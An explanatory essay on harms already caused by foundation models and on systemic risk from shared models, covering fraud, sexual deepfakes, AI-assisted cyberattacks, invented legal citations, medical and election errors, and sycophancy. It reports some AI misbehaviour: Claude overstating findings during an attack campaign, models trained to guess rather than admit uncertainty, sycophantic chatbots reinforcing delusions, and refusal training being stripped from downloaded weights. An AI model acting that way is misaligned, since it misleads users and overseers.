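# The harm foundation models already cause and the systemic risks of building more of society on them

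## Foundation models, local harm and systemic risk

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and many other people then adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT models are the best known; others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. The name comes from a 2021 report by researchers at Stanford University. Lawmakers and officials mostly prefer the term "general-purpose AI model". The EU AI Act's definition, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page, is based on the same two features: the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other developers can build it into their own systems.

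People who worry about foundation models make two claims that are easy to confuse. They say that the models already do significant harm, and that building them into more of society puts whole systems at risk, beyond any harm to individual users. Evidence for the first claim is not necessarily evidence for the second, because a product can injure many people individually without endangering any system.

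### From the model to the user

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers make such a model. The developer first gathers and cleans an immense quantity of text, images and other material from the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, processing billions or trillions of examples while the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts act on one another. This produces a base model that has broad abilities but is not specialised for any particular task. In post-training, the developer trains it further on selected examples and rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. The whole process costs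 hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Adapting a finished model costs far less, so a few companies train such models and many others build on them.

A finished model reaches those other companies in one of two ways. The provider, the company or group that makes the model available, can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers' software send requests over the internet through an API, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. If a provider's machines go down, every application that sends requests to them goes down too, whereas downloaded copies keep running. But the provider can fix a flaw in a hosted model for all its customers at once. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so a flaw discovered later may remain in all of them.

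Customer service provides an example of the chain. Suppose a software firm sells a help-desk chatbot to electricity suppliers. The firm has no model of its own, so it pays a provider for access to one. It writes standing instructions ("you are the assistant of this electricity company"), attaches a database of tariffs and rules, adds a filter for abusive messages, and sells the result under its own name. A supplier puts the chatbot on its website, where a customer who has fallen behind with her bill asks whether the company can cut her off in winter. The firm's software sends her question to the provider's machines, along with the instructions and a page or two from the database. The model's reply appears under the supplier's logo. The customer has probably never heard of the software firm and has no way to know which model wrote her answer.

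The help desk is a downstream application, meaning a product or service built on a foundation model. If its answer is wrong, the fault may lie in the firm's outdated database or the supplier's settings, in which case only this help desk is affected. The fault may also lie in the model, in which case the same weakness underlies other firms' help desks and products in trades unrelated to electricity. The consumer products that people call "an AI" are also applications. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

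Very large numbers of people are now the end users in such chains. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and over 100 million of them were paying, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Microsoft estimates in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) that the share of the world's working-age people who use AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of the year. It reached 18.8% in the second quarter, with 28.8% in the richer countries of the global North and 16.2% in the South, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026).

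These figures count people who open an AI product on purpose. Microsoft's indicator covers selected websites and apps and leaves out AI features inside other software, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), so it doesn't count the electricity customer. User counts understate how many people a foundation model affects, and they don't measure how many applications are built on the same model.

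### Harm, risk and failing together

Harm here means damage to someone's health, property, rights or livelihood, or to things people collectively depend on. The EU AI Act's list of "serious incidents" gives examples of severe harm: a death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the law that protects fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a frequent small harm can carry the same risk as a rare enormous one.

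Local harm is limited to the people affected by a single use or application. An electricity customer who gets a wrong answer and pays a fee she did not owe has suffered a local harm. If a thousand customers get unrelated wrong answers over a year, the total harm may be large, but it is still local, and the electricity business keeps running. Systemic risk is the risk that many parts of a system fail together, or that the whole system stops working as it should.

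Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. They come about in two basic ways. In a common-cause failure, one fault in a shared component stops several things at once. A power cut in a street stops the baker's oven and the dentist's drill together, though the two businesses have no dealings with each other. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. A driver brakes hard on a motorway, the car behind runs into him, and the car behind that runs into both. The two kinds of failure call for different protections. A generator helps the dentist, while the drivers needed more distance between them.

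Correlation makes simultaneous failures more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose 100 companies each run a chatbot, and each chatbot is out of order on 1% of days. On average, one is down each day. If the breakdowns are independent, ten or more chatbots will be down on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If every breakdown instead comes from a single model beneath all 100, the average is still one a day, but all 100 fail together on three or four days a year and none fails on the other days. For *n* applications that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail at once is *p*ⁿ under independence and *p* under a perfect common cause. The expected number of failures is *np* in both cases.

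Since the averages are the same, correlation matters only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If a hundred failures on one day did exactly a hundred times the harm of one failure, the expected harm would be the same whether they happened together or apart. Harm often does grow faster. When one supplier's chatbot is down, its customers telephone and the staff cope, but when every supplier's chatbot is down, the telephone lines jam as well. This is an empirical claim, though, and it will be false for many applications.

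### Three official and scholarly uses of "systemic risk"

In finance, systemic risk means the risk that a whole financial system or market collapses, rather than a single firm whose failure the others can absorb. Most of the damage comes from failures that cascade through the links between firms. A bank that fails cannot repay the banks it owes money to, and some of those may fail in turn. Lenders who see this happening get scared and hold on to their cash, and then even sound firms cannot borrow. The collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 is the usual example. Regulators concerned with systemic risk consider how connected a firm is as well as how big it is, because a medium-sized firm can bring down larger ones, depending on its place in the network.

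Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" more broadly, for "risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI". They discuss two at length, the effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own informed choices. Neither depends on a model failing, since a model that did office work flawlessly might put more people out of work than a faulty one. The report lists fabricated facts and flawed code separately, as malfunctions. If one bad model stopped a hundred help desks on the same day, the failure would therefore have no obvious place among the report's systemic risks, though an engineer would call it systemic.

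The legal meaning is different again, as Bengio and colleagues themselves note. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through the companies that build on the model to the people who use the result. The examples in *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, range from major accidents and discriminatory content to a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city.

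The phrase about the value chain sounds like a description of a shared fault on its way down from a model to its applications. In practice the emphasis lies elsewhere. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to comply with the Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code singles out four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has the same four:

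- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

All four could be catastrophic without correlated failure. One person who obtains workable instructions for a pathogen from one model could cause a disaster while every application built on that model kept working normally. A cyberattack on a power grid might well set off a cascade, but the code would cover it even if it didn't. The code's list of characteristics confirms this reading. The three essential characteristics repeat the three elements of Article 3(65), while "compounding or cascading" appears only among six further characteristics that contribute to a finding of systemic risk.

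The mismatch also runs in the other direction. If ten thousand help desks relied on the same cheap, older model, one fault could make them all give the same wrong answer about disconnection in winter. That fault would be a textbook common cause, but the risk is hardly specific to frontier capabilities, so it may fall outside the legal definition altogether. The code leaves room for correlated failure in advanced models. Providers have to look beyond the four headings, and the code points them to risks to critical sectors and economic security, and to the number of businesses that use a model. Still, a provider could write a thorough assessment under each of the four headings without considering how many applications would fail on the same day.

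### The argument in premises

With the terms fixed, the case for worrying about systems as well as users comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Foundation models already do significant harm.
2. Many applications share the same few models.
3. A fault in a shared model makes the applications built on it fail together.
4. Integration, the building of models into more of what society depends on, raises the stakes of a failure and removes the alternatives.
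5. So building more of society on these models creates systemic risk.

Premises 2 to 4 have to hold for the same applications. If ten thousand recipe apps share a model that confuses baking soda with baking powder, their failures are perfectly correlated but don't threaten society as a whole. If a hospital depends entirely on a program nobody else uses, the danger is serious but confined to that hospital. The conclusion also applies much more strongly to some sectors than to others.

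Premise 1 needs cases, counts and comparisons. A well-documented case proves that a kind of harm occurs, but showing how common it is requires a count of cases and some idea of how many uses went well. The harm must also be compared with what would have happened without the model. A swindler who writes his letters with a chatbot might have written them by hand, so only the marginal harm, the part that would not have happened otherwise, can be attributed to the model. The rest of the argument could hold without this premise, just as a power station is a shared point of failure even in a year with no power cuts. But the premise adds proof that faults in these models hurt people in practice.

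The right evidence for premise 2 would be a map of which applications run on which models, but companies have commercial reasons to keep that private. Brand names are a poor guide, because two rival help desks may send their requests to the same model. Separate models may also share some faults, because developers sometimes train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The extreme case is a monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same model.

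Premise 3 needs more evidence than the fact that products share a model, because each downstream developer adds instructions, data and filters that may block a fault in one product and let it through in another. The evidence could be records of incidents in which one fault reached several products, or measurements of how often applications go wrong on the same cases. Such measurements mean little without a null model, a statistical assumption about how often independent models would agree anyway.

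A defender of shared models can accept premise 3 and still favor sharing, because the shared model may be better than what each company could produce alone. Suppose the model shared by the 100 chatbots fails on 0.1% of days, whereas separate models would each fail on 1%. Total failures fall by 90%, but all 100 chatbots now fail on the same day about once every three years, which was practically impossible when they failed independently. Whether sharing is still better overall depends on how bad such a day would be, which is the subject of premise 4.

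The premise concerns both the stakes and the alternatives. The stakes depend on what an application is allowed to do. A help desk that only answers questions can do less damage than an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or placing orders with little supervision. The alternatives are whatever remains when the model is gone, such as a second provider, an older program or staff who still know how to do the work. The best evidence would come from real outages and from drills in which an organisation switches its model off and times the recovery. There may be no record of the worst outcomes, because systemic failures can be rare and ChatGPT is only four years old. A typical OECD country, for example, has a systemic financial crisis about once in 43 years.

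## Fraud, sexual images and cyberattacks made with foundation models

Cases that support premise 1 are easiest to find in deliberate misuse, because there is a culprit and often a victim who complains. The model usually works properly, drafting a letter or altering a photograph much as it would for an honest customer, and the harm comes from what this customer wanted. Such cases are therefore weak evidence about applications failing together, but good evidence that people already get hurt.

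### Fraud

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message in the name of the company's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call where the only other participants were fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee went on to make 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million). Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the executives in advance and used AI to add voices.

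The fraudsters still had to do most of the work themselves. They chose the firm, found the footage, invented the transaction and arranged accounts to receive the money. AI contributed the likenesses that overcame the employee's doubts. It is less clear whether a foundation model produced them, because specialised models can also clone voices and swap faces. The same uncertainty applies to almost every statistic about "AI fraud".

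Large-scale fraud depends more on conversation, which language models can help write. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) recounts a talk in August 2026 by Eric Huber, who works at TD Bank on disrupting criminals. He showed software for managing fraud victims that looks like an ordinary sales tool, with daily targets and a record of each victim from first message to final payment. Many of the workers are trafficked people in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar. In one tool, the worker loads a victim's profile and an invented persona, and the software drafts the next reply. It can also clone voices, and translation software lets the worker write to victims in languages he doesn't speak. Huber added that a person still runs the scam, and the software makes that person more productive.

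The ASIS International account of the FBI's latest crime figures describes similar advantages for fraudsters. Chat generators let them hold thousands of varied conversations, and deepfakes make celebrities and chief executives appear to endorse their schemes. On a smaller scale, fraudsters can use a cloned voice to impersonate a grandchild in trouble. INTERPOL (2026) has started a public campaign about scammers who mimic friends, colleagues and relatives.

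Experiments suggest that such imitations can fool people. In studies that Bengio and colleagues review, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time, and people who had chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. Combined video, audio and text seemed easier to detect than text or audio alone. These results don't measure how many people lose money to such imitations.

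The best new figures on online crime involving AI come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public and counted AI cases separately for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to the trade site PPC Land. In total, it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion, so AI cases made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

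The average loss in an AI case was about $40,000, nearly twice the $21,000 average for all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 70% of the AI total, compared with about 41% of losses overall. Investment scams are often long cons for large sums, with or without AI, so the higher average does not show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million in AI-related scams, according to AARP, the American association for older people. That is 39% of the AI losses, close to the group's 37% share of all losses, so AI does not seem to have changed who gets robbed.

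The FBI's $893 million figure could be too low or too high. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it a floor because it includes only the AI use that victims noticed and reported, and victims may not notice a good fake. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't prove that the scammer used a model. Someone who lost his savings to a bogus "AI trading" fund might mention AI even if the scammer never used it.

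There is no American trend yet because 2025 was the first year of the count. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned in November 2026 that scams involving AI had risen by almost 400% in a year, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). That is nearly five times as many, but without the starting number we can't tell how many scams that is. Some of the rise may also be due to victims and officials learning to recognise AI.

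These harms are local, but one example in the SmarterArticles account suggests a wider risk. Nigerian fraud rings use a kit called ProKYC to forge the "selfie with ID" pictures, complete with false location data, that banks ask for when a customer opens an account remotely. A cheap forgery that gets past this check at one bank may get past it at every bank that uses the same check. The banks would then share a weakness in their security procedure, even if none of them used a foundation model.

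### Sexual images of adults

An offender can make a sexual image of a real person by putting a photograph of them, usually an ordinary one from social media, through a "nudify" app, which makes them appear undressed. Such forgeries used to take skill and patience. Bengio and colleagues note that most of these apps explicitly target women, and that abusive partners also use sexual deepfakes. Labels and detectors offer victims little protection, because a victim can suffer even if every viewer knows the picture is fake.

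Bengio and colleagues also repeat an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. The figure dates from 2019, when Deeptrace, a security company in Amsterdam, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Most people who made such videos then used face-swapping programs that they had to train on many pictures of one person. General image generators that need only a single photograph and a sentence of text came about three years later. The 96% figure therefore shows that sexual abuse was the main use of deepfakes before foundation models arrived, which matters for any estimate of marginal harm. It doesn't measure the share today, when people also make AI videos for advertisements and jokes.

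Surveys give a better idea of how many people are affected. Bengio and colleagues cite one of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Some victims may not know that such images exist, and other respondents may wrongly suspect that they do. Bengio and colleagues also cite a finding that 15% of British adults have seen pornographic deepfakes, but this doesn't show how many people are victims, since many viewers may have seen images of the same person.

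The largest known episode took place in public on X, Elon Musk's social network, which has a chatbot called Grok built in, made by his company xAI. On 29 December 2025 X launched a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok, and many users asked it to undress women whose photographs they had found on the site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, according to the Scottish magazine Holyrood. The group also estimated that Grok produced a sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds, or about 23,000 over the same period.

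A second group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Neither measure is a count of victims, since some of the people in swimwear may not exist, some may have asked for the picture, and the three million was extrapolated from a sample. But even if the true number were a tenth of that, 300,000 images in 11 days would be far more than forgers could have made by hand.

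Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and three days later Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether the company had met its legal duty to protect people in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying ones. The next morning, users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The change reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the separate Grok assistant on X. In February Ofcom explained the limits on how Britain's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots.

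The episode is unusually strong evidence that a provider can bear part of the responsibility. The same business controlled the model, the application and the network on which the pictures spread. Users chose to make the pictures, but X gave them a free tool for doing so, and its later restrictions showed that it could have offered a more limited one.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and assesses child abuse material online, keeps the most detailed public count of AI-generated child sexual abuse images. It assessed 6,310 of these images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026...* (2026). Most of the children depicted were girls.

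In 2025, the IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos. 65% of the videos fell into the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

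Growth rates in this area can be misleading. In *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), the IWF reported that AI videos rose by 26,362% during 2025. The arithmetic is correct, but it implies a starting point of just 13 videos. The 14% rise in the combined total implies about 7,000 still images in 2024. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply, and still images then rose steeply in 2026.

 

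The counts also include only what analysts found, and one offender may generate hundreds of pictures of the same child, so the counts don't show how many victims there are.

The IWF reports that the videos often include real, recognisable children. Schools have also reported pupils using nudify apps to make and share pictures of girls they knew. British under-18s can ask Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. In the first six months of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may not have involved AI. UK law treats a realistic AI image of child sexual abuse like a photograph even if no real child appears in it, as the IWF explains in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

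### Cyberattacks

Language models can help a cybercriminal who already has a target, a motive and at least some idea of how to break into computers. They can write code, explain unfamiliar systems, sort through stolen files and draft a ransom note in good English. This mostly lets one person work faster and handle more victims.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November 2025 the company described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, but sometimes overstated what it had found. The attackers got into only a few of their targets, so most of the attempts are evidence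 of intent and ability rather than of harm done.

Bengio and colleagues report that Google's security researchers found malicious software that calls on an AI model while running to change its own behaviour. This shows that someone built such a program, but not that it did any damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective through 2027. Models have become better at finding weaknesses in software, and AI agents have even broken into outside systems during tests with no criminal involved, but neither development shows that criminals have used these abilities against victims.

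Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock or steal files for money. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in a year, and a 92.7% rise in the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families. They judged in February 2026 that AI's contribution to the growth in data theft appeared limited and was probably secondary to other causes, although some attackers would have been unlikely to launch their attacks without it. Up to then, AI had mainly made existing methods faster or larger in scale. Better detection could also explain part of the increase. Defenders also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them, so even a clear count of AI-assisted attacks would leave out the attacks that AI prevented.

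### What a provider can prevent

A provider that hosts its own model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. These safeguards can fail, though the provider still has records when they do. A request to find the flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the program's owner, and Anthropic's cases involved a hosted model with safeguards.

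With a downloadable model, most of these defences disappear. Users can leave out the filter, because it is a separate program. They can retrain the weights on examples of compliance until the model stops refusing, then pass the altered copy to others. They also don't need an account that the developer could close. As Bengio and colleagues point out, attackers who use capable downloadable models can move their work entirely offline, where no one can oversee it.

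Developers have their best chance to prevent a model from being used to make sexual images before they release it. A model trained without such images is harder to adapt to make them, and Bengio and colleagues describe filtering them from the training data as an increasingly effective barrier. Developers haven't always done this. The same review reports that a 2023 study found hundreds of child abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other well-known image generators. After release, prevention depends more on the law. The UK has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate child abuse material, but the police still have to find the people who do it.

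Public evidence on criminals' use of language models in cyberattacks also underrepresents downloaded models. Nearly all of it comes from companies that monitored their own hosted services or from investigators who found traces afterwards. Providers' reports don't cover criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers, and victims may have no way to tell that a model was used.

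## Harm from models' errors and from their conversations with users

Unlike fraud and hacking, most cases of false answers, biased ratings or damaging conversations involve no intent to harm. The lawyer wants a real precedent, the patient wants the right diagnosis, and the provider would rather supply both. These cases are more relevant to shared failure than fraud is, because the weakness is often in the model itself.

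### How a model produces a fluent falsehood

In pre-training, a language model learns to continue a text with the words most likely to come next. For common facts, those words are usually true, because thousands of documents repeat them. Rare facts are harder to learn. The format of an American legal citation (two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year) appears in millions of documents, so a model can reproduce it perfectly. But the page number of an obscure judgment may appear only once, and the model cannot infer it from the format. When a lawyer asks for a precedent, the model may therefore produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that never existed. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations.

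The usual way of scoring models discourages them from answering "I don't know", which post-training ought to teach them to do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it beats abstaining even when *p* is 1%. Suppose the test instead subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

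Users get little warning when a model is wrong. A person who gives a precise, fluent answer usually knows the subject, but a model often sounds just as confident when its facts are wrong. Checking the answer takes time, often the time the user hoped to save. Users also check a tool less the more often it has been right, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

### Invented court cases

Courts keep the best record of these errors, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a brief cites. In 2023, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin began *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It had 1,352 cases by April 2026. The total reached 1,600 in June, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and 2,184 on 10 October,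 according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the cases. People who represented themselves were involved in 885 of those and lawyers in 587. By Vaquill's count, the American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 and a monetary penalty in 158. The median penalty was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

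Some penalties were more severe than a fine. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and said that an earlier admission might have led to a lighter penalty. A New York federal judge imposed "case-terminating" sanctions on an attorney and then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT. Clients can suffer for their lawyers' mistakes, and opponents and courts waste time on cases that don't exist.

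The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many fabrications went unnoticed. Volunteers send in many of the cases, so some of the growth may reflect better reporting. The database also gives little information about which models are worst, since most entries for American lawyers don't identify the tool. Some entries involve products made for lawyers, which usually search a library of real documents and pass the results to the model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, helps, but a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. Whichever tool they use, lawyers who sign a brief without reading the cases it cites are partly responsible for the errors.

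### Medical advice

In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). A bad answer can therefore keep someone away from a doctor who would have corrected it. An answer can also be too vague to follow. *CARE-Bench* describes a reply about dizziness that combined advice to watch the symptoms at home, conditions for seeking urgent care, and a request for more information.

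Tests of chatbots' written answers to medical questions give alarming but variable results. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that reviewers rated a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots "highly problematic". *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that measured triage failure depends on the test format as well as the model.

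*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic material, 100 cases built from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Depending on the model, following its advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test.

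Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than any model's advice. The automatic grading was also strict, counting an action as missing if the model only implied it. When Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist doctors access to GPT-5.4, the doctors' plans improved but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The doctors often left out good suggestions the model had made. So trained users don't believe everything a model tells them, and some of the risk comes from ignoring good advice.

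Patients don't describe symptoms the way doctors do, which makes models' diagnoses much less accurate. In research cited by *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), diagnostic accuracy fell from 94.5% on prepared case descriptions to 34.5% when laypeople had to supply the details. Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested a remedy on 13,917 people who described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four asked follow-up questions before listing possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

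In 517 of these cases, doctors also made diagnoses from the same transcripts. The chatbot was the only one with the right diagnosis among its top five about 2.6 times as often as the doctor was. This is strong evidence that a model can interpret a conversation well, but the doctors could not examine the patients or ask their own questions, and the study relied on participants' own reports for the correct diagnoses.

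The best evidence on what patients then do comes from a public hospital in China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot warned about side effects or other dangers in 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer still lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

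Chen and colleagues found no worse outcomes in the short term, and since Chinese doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, some of the change may have been good for patients. But patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. The chatbot's caution would be hard to fault in any single conversation, but over thousands of conversations it shifted the hospital's prescriptions and tests in line with the developer's safeguards, a change no one at the hospital had chosen.

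### Voting information

Models have difficulty with election rules because the rules vary by state and county and change between elections. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* explains that a voter who gets last year's deadline or another state's rule can miss a registration date or submit an incomplete application.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put common voter questions to seven AI products for a nonprofit group. The results appear in Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). In the October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a step.

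Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the public website. If Anthropic's explanation is correct, products that downstream developers build through the same kind of interface may also lack those safeguards.

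Other studies give higher figures because they count different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of voting answers in one study were incomplete or outdated. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections in general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). All three studies examined chatbots' answers but not their effects on voters, so they can't show how many people lost a vote.

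### Conversations with vulnerable users

A model can also do harm through sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Models learn this habit because developers train them on people's preferences in post-training, and people like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that human raters sometimes preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with them to a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did.

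A model that agrees too readily is a nuisance for most users, but it is more dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality, because it doesn't question false beliefs as a friend might. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so once a false belief has gone unchallenged, later replies tend to build on it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. That August, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

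Several deaths have led to lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI that November, four over suicides and three over delusions or other breakdowns. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself.

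Nobody disputes that the deaths occurred or that the people had long conversations with chatbots, but it is much harder to establish whether they would have lived without the chatbots. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It says that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. In May 2025 the Florida judge in the Garcia case ruled that the law permitted most of the claims to proceed, but did not rule on what caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which leaves the cause of death undecided in those cases. No court had by then decided whether a chatbot had caused a suicide.

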